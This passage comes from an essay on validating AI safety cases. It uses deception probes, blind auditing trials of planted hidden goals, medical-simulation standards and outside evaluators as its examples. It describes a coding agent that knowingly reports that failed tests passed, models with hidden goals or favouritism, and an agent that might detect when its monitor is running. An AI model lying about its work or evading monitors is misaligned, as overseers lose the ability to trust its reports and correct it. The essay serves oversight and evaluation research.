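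Combining runs of one method has limits too. If Anthropic's investigating agents each succeeded independently 13% of the time, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. Combining "many" agents raised the success rate to 42%. Either the agents tended to fail together, which would fit Anthropic's remark that they fixate on early hypotheses, or the final step didn't always recognise a correct answer among the wrong ones, which also happened in the saboteur exercise.

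Methods that look for different things can still complement each other. No interpretability tool revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, but when the agent could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the flaw in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on the other. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. So a developer shouldn't assume that the methods miss flaws independently, or that they all miss the same ones. It should run all the methods on the same blind cases, report how many flaws none of them found, and use that figure in Bayes' rule.

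### Borrowing from medical simulations

Medical device makers have a procedure for deciding how far a validated result applies. Much of their evidence comes from computer simulations, and they can't test every simulation in the conditions that matter because some of those conditions would injure a patient. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the V&V 40 standard for this purpose in 2018, and the US Food and Drug Administration built on it in its 2023 guidance for manufacturers.

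The manufacturer first states the question the simulation should help answer and the exact role it will play, called the context of use. It then considers how much the decision will depend on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the dependence and the potential harm, the better the evidence has to be. The manufacturer also assesses applicability, which is whether the quantities and conditions in the validation tests are relevant to the context of use.

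Suppose engineers have compared a simulation of stress in a hip implant with laboratory tests on a medium implant under walking loads, and the manufacturer wants to use the simulation for a large implant in a patient who stumbles. Both the size and the load differ, so the engineers have to explain why neither difference matters or test again. They can often explain this with physics, because the metal obeys the same laws at both sizes.

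The coding company could assess its deception probe in the same way:

| What differs | In the validation test | In use | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Reports labelled deceptive, mostly manufactured | Reports the agent knows to be false | A sample of real reports, checked against test logs |
| Jobs | 2,000 held-out reports | Customers' current work | Replays of recent jobs |
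| Model | The version tested | The version on sale | The same tests on every new version |
| Situation | Possibly recognisable as a test | Real work | Measurements on real traffic |
| Type of statement | "All tests pass" | "I checked the code for security problems" | Nothing dependable yet |

The company has no equivalent of the physics, so it usually has to close a gap with new measurements. Where it can't, it should give no credit. How much evidence it needs also depends on how the probe is used. If people read every report anyway, a lie that the probe misses does little harm. If they read only the reports that the probe flags, the company relies heavily on the probe and needs stronger evidence.

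### The claim, rewritten

The company's original safety case cited a 95% catch rate on held-out data. Suppose it has since compared a random sample of customers' reports with the test logs and found 400 that were knowingly false, of which the probe had flagged 348, or 87%. The safety case could now read:

> When version 3.2 of the agent knowingly tells a customer that failed tests passed, the probe flags at least 83% of those reports, with 95% confidence. This applies only to Java and Python jobs with automated tests, for customers like those sampled in October. For other languages, and for statements that the test logs cannot confirm or refute, the probe gets no credit and a person reads every report. The claim assumes that the logs are accurate, that reviewers can tell lies from honest mistakes, and that customers who share their logs resemble those who don't. The company will withdraw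 the claim if it changes the agent's weights or the probe's threshold, if more than 5% of a month's jobs fall outside the stated kinds, if a monthly sample of at least 100 false reports shows a catch rate below 83%, or if anyone finds that the agent can recognise when the probe is running.

The new number is lower than the old one and covers fewer reports, but it applies to the reports customers receive and is easier to prove wrong. The conditions for withdrawal matter because the company writes them before it has a reason to keep selling the agent despite bad news. Meeting one of these conditions should lead to a new assessment, since a catch rate slightly below 83% in one month could be due to chance.

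Anthropic's statement about its person-weeks of investigation needs more work, because there is no sample of real hidden goals to check it against. Its own rough measure from April, the fraction of inputs that set off misaligned computation, offers a way to state the scope. With invented figures, the claim might read:

> In blind trials, the investigators found the planted goal in 29 of 29 models. Each goal was active in at least 20 of 200 listed contexts. This result gives 95% confidence that they would find at least 90% of goals like these in a model of similar ability. The company lowers its estimate of the risk from such goals accordingly. It claims no reduction for goals active in fewer contexts, or for goals that a model has learned to hide better than the test models could.

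An outsider could check every part of this except whether a natural goal would resemble the planted ones. The safety case has to assume that it would, but stating the assumption lets a reviewer apply a discount. For example, a reviewer might think there is a 50% chance that a natural goal would resemble the planted ones, and assume that the investigators would miss any that did not. That reviewer would use a sensitivity of 45% for pervasive goals. If context-dependent goals get no credit, a clean result would then lower the 5% risk to 3.9%.

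The claim should also name events that would reopen it, such as a missed goal in a later blind trial, a real incident in a context the investigators had listed, or any sign that the developer used the same tools to train the model. The incident that Anthropic discovered in August shows that such evidence can arrive months after a decision, when the developer may already have cited the claim in assessments of later models.

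### Who decides whether the credit is fair

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, addresses part of this problem. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to make evaluations of their most capable models internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. External validity means that results from the test environment are a good enough guide to behaviour outside it. A developer can support it by describing the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from real use, and an applicability table would be a natural way to do this. But the code sets no minimum sensitivity or number of trials, and it gives no rule for how much a clean interpretability result should lower a risk estimate. It also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, so someone other than the developer should at least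 see the argument.

Outside evaluators sometimes reach a different verdict. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research and development, which rated the risk as very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR had seen non-public material, so readers without access to it can't fully check the reasons for either verdict. METR does describe its review process in an appendix, and it reviewed two dated versions of the sabotage report separately, so it is clear which text each judgement concerns.

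Cotra, who works with METR, argues that trusted evaluators aren't enough. Outsiders will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but as far as possible they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on hard scientific questions. Cotra expects that publishing the evidence would let rival companies learn each other's methods in enough detail to try them. It would also let scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, take part in setting standards, and help everyone tell a thorough evaluator from a lenient one.

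Cotra also doubts that verifying safety cases should be the priority now. Cotra thinks that companies' claims are vague and the science of measuring loss of control is too young, so outside investigators should spend their time producing new evidence, even if it doesn't fit a claim that a company has already made. This is a fair criticism of putting much effort into wording. A precise number can make a claim look more scientific than the four or ten trials behind it. But the rewritten claims are useful even before anyone can complete them, because the blanks (how many contexts, how many blind trials, which flaws everyone missed) show which experiments somebody should run.

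A developer can't publish everything. Cotra accepts that evaluators have to protect trade secrets, and METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods without releasing the prompts. Publishing the planted goals from blind trials, and the transcripts that exposed them, may also put them in the training data of later models, and the trials would then no longer be blind. A developer could publish the results, a summary of the missed cases and the cases it has retired, while an outside evaluator keeps a fresh set that neither the developer nor its models have seen.
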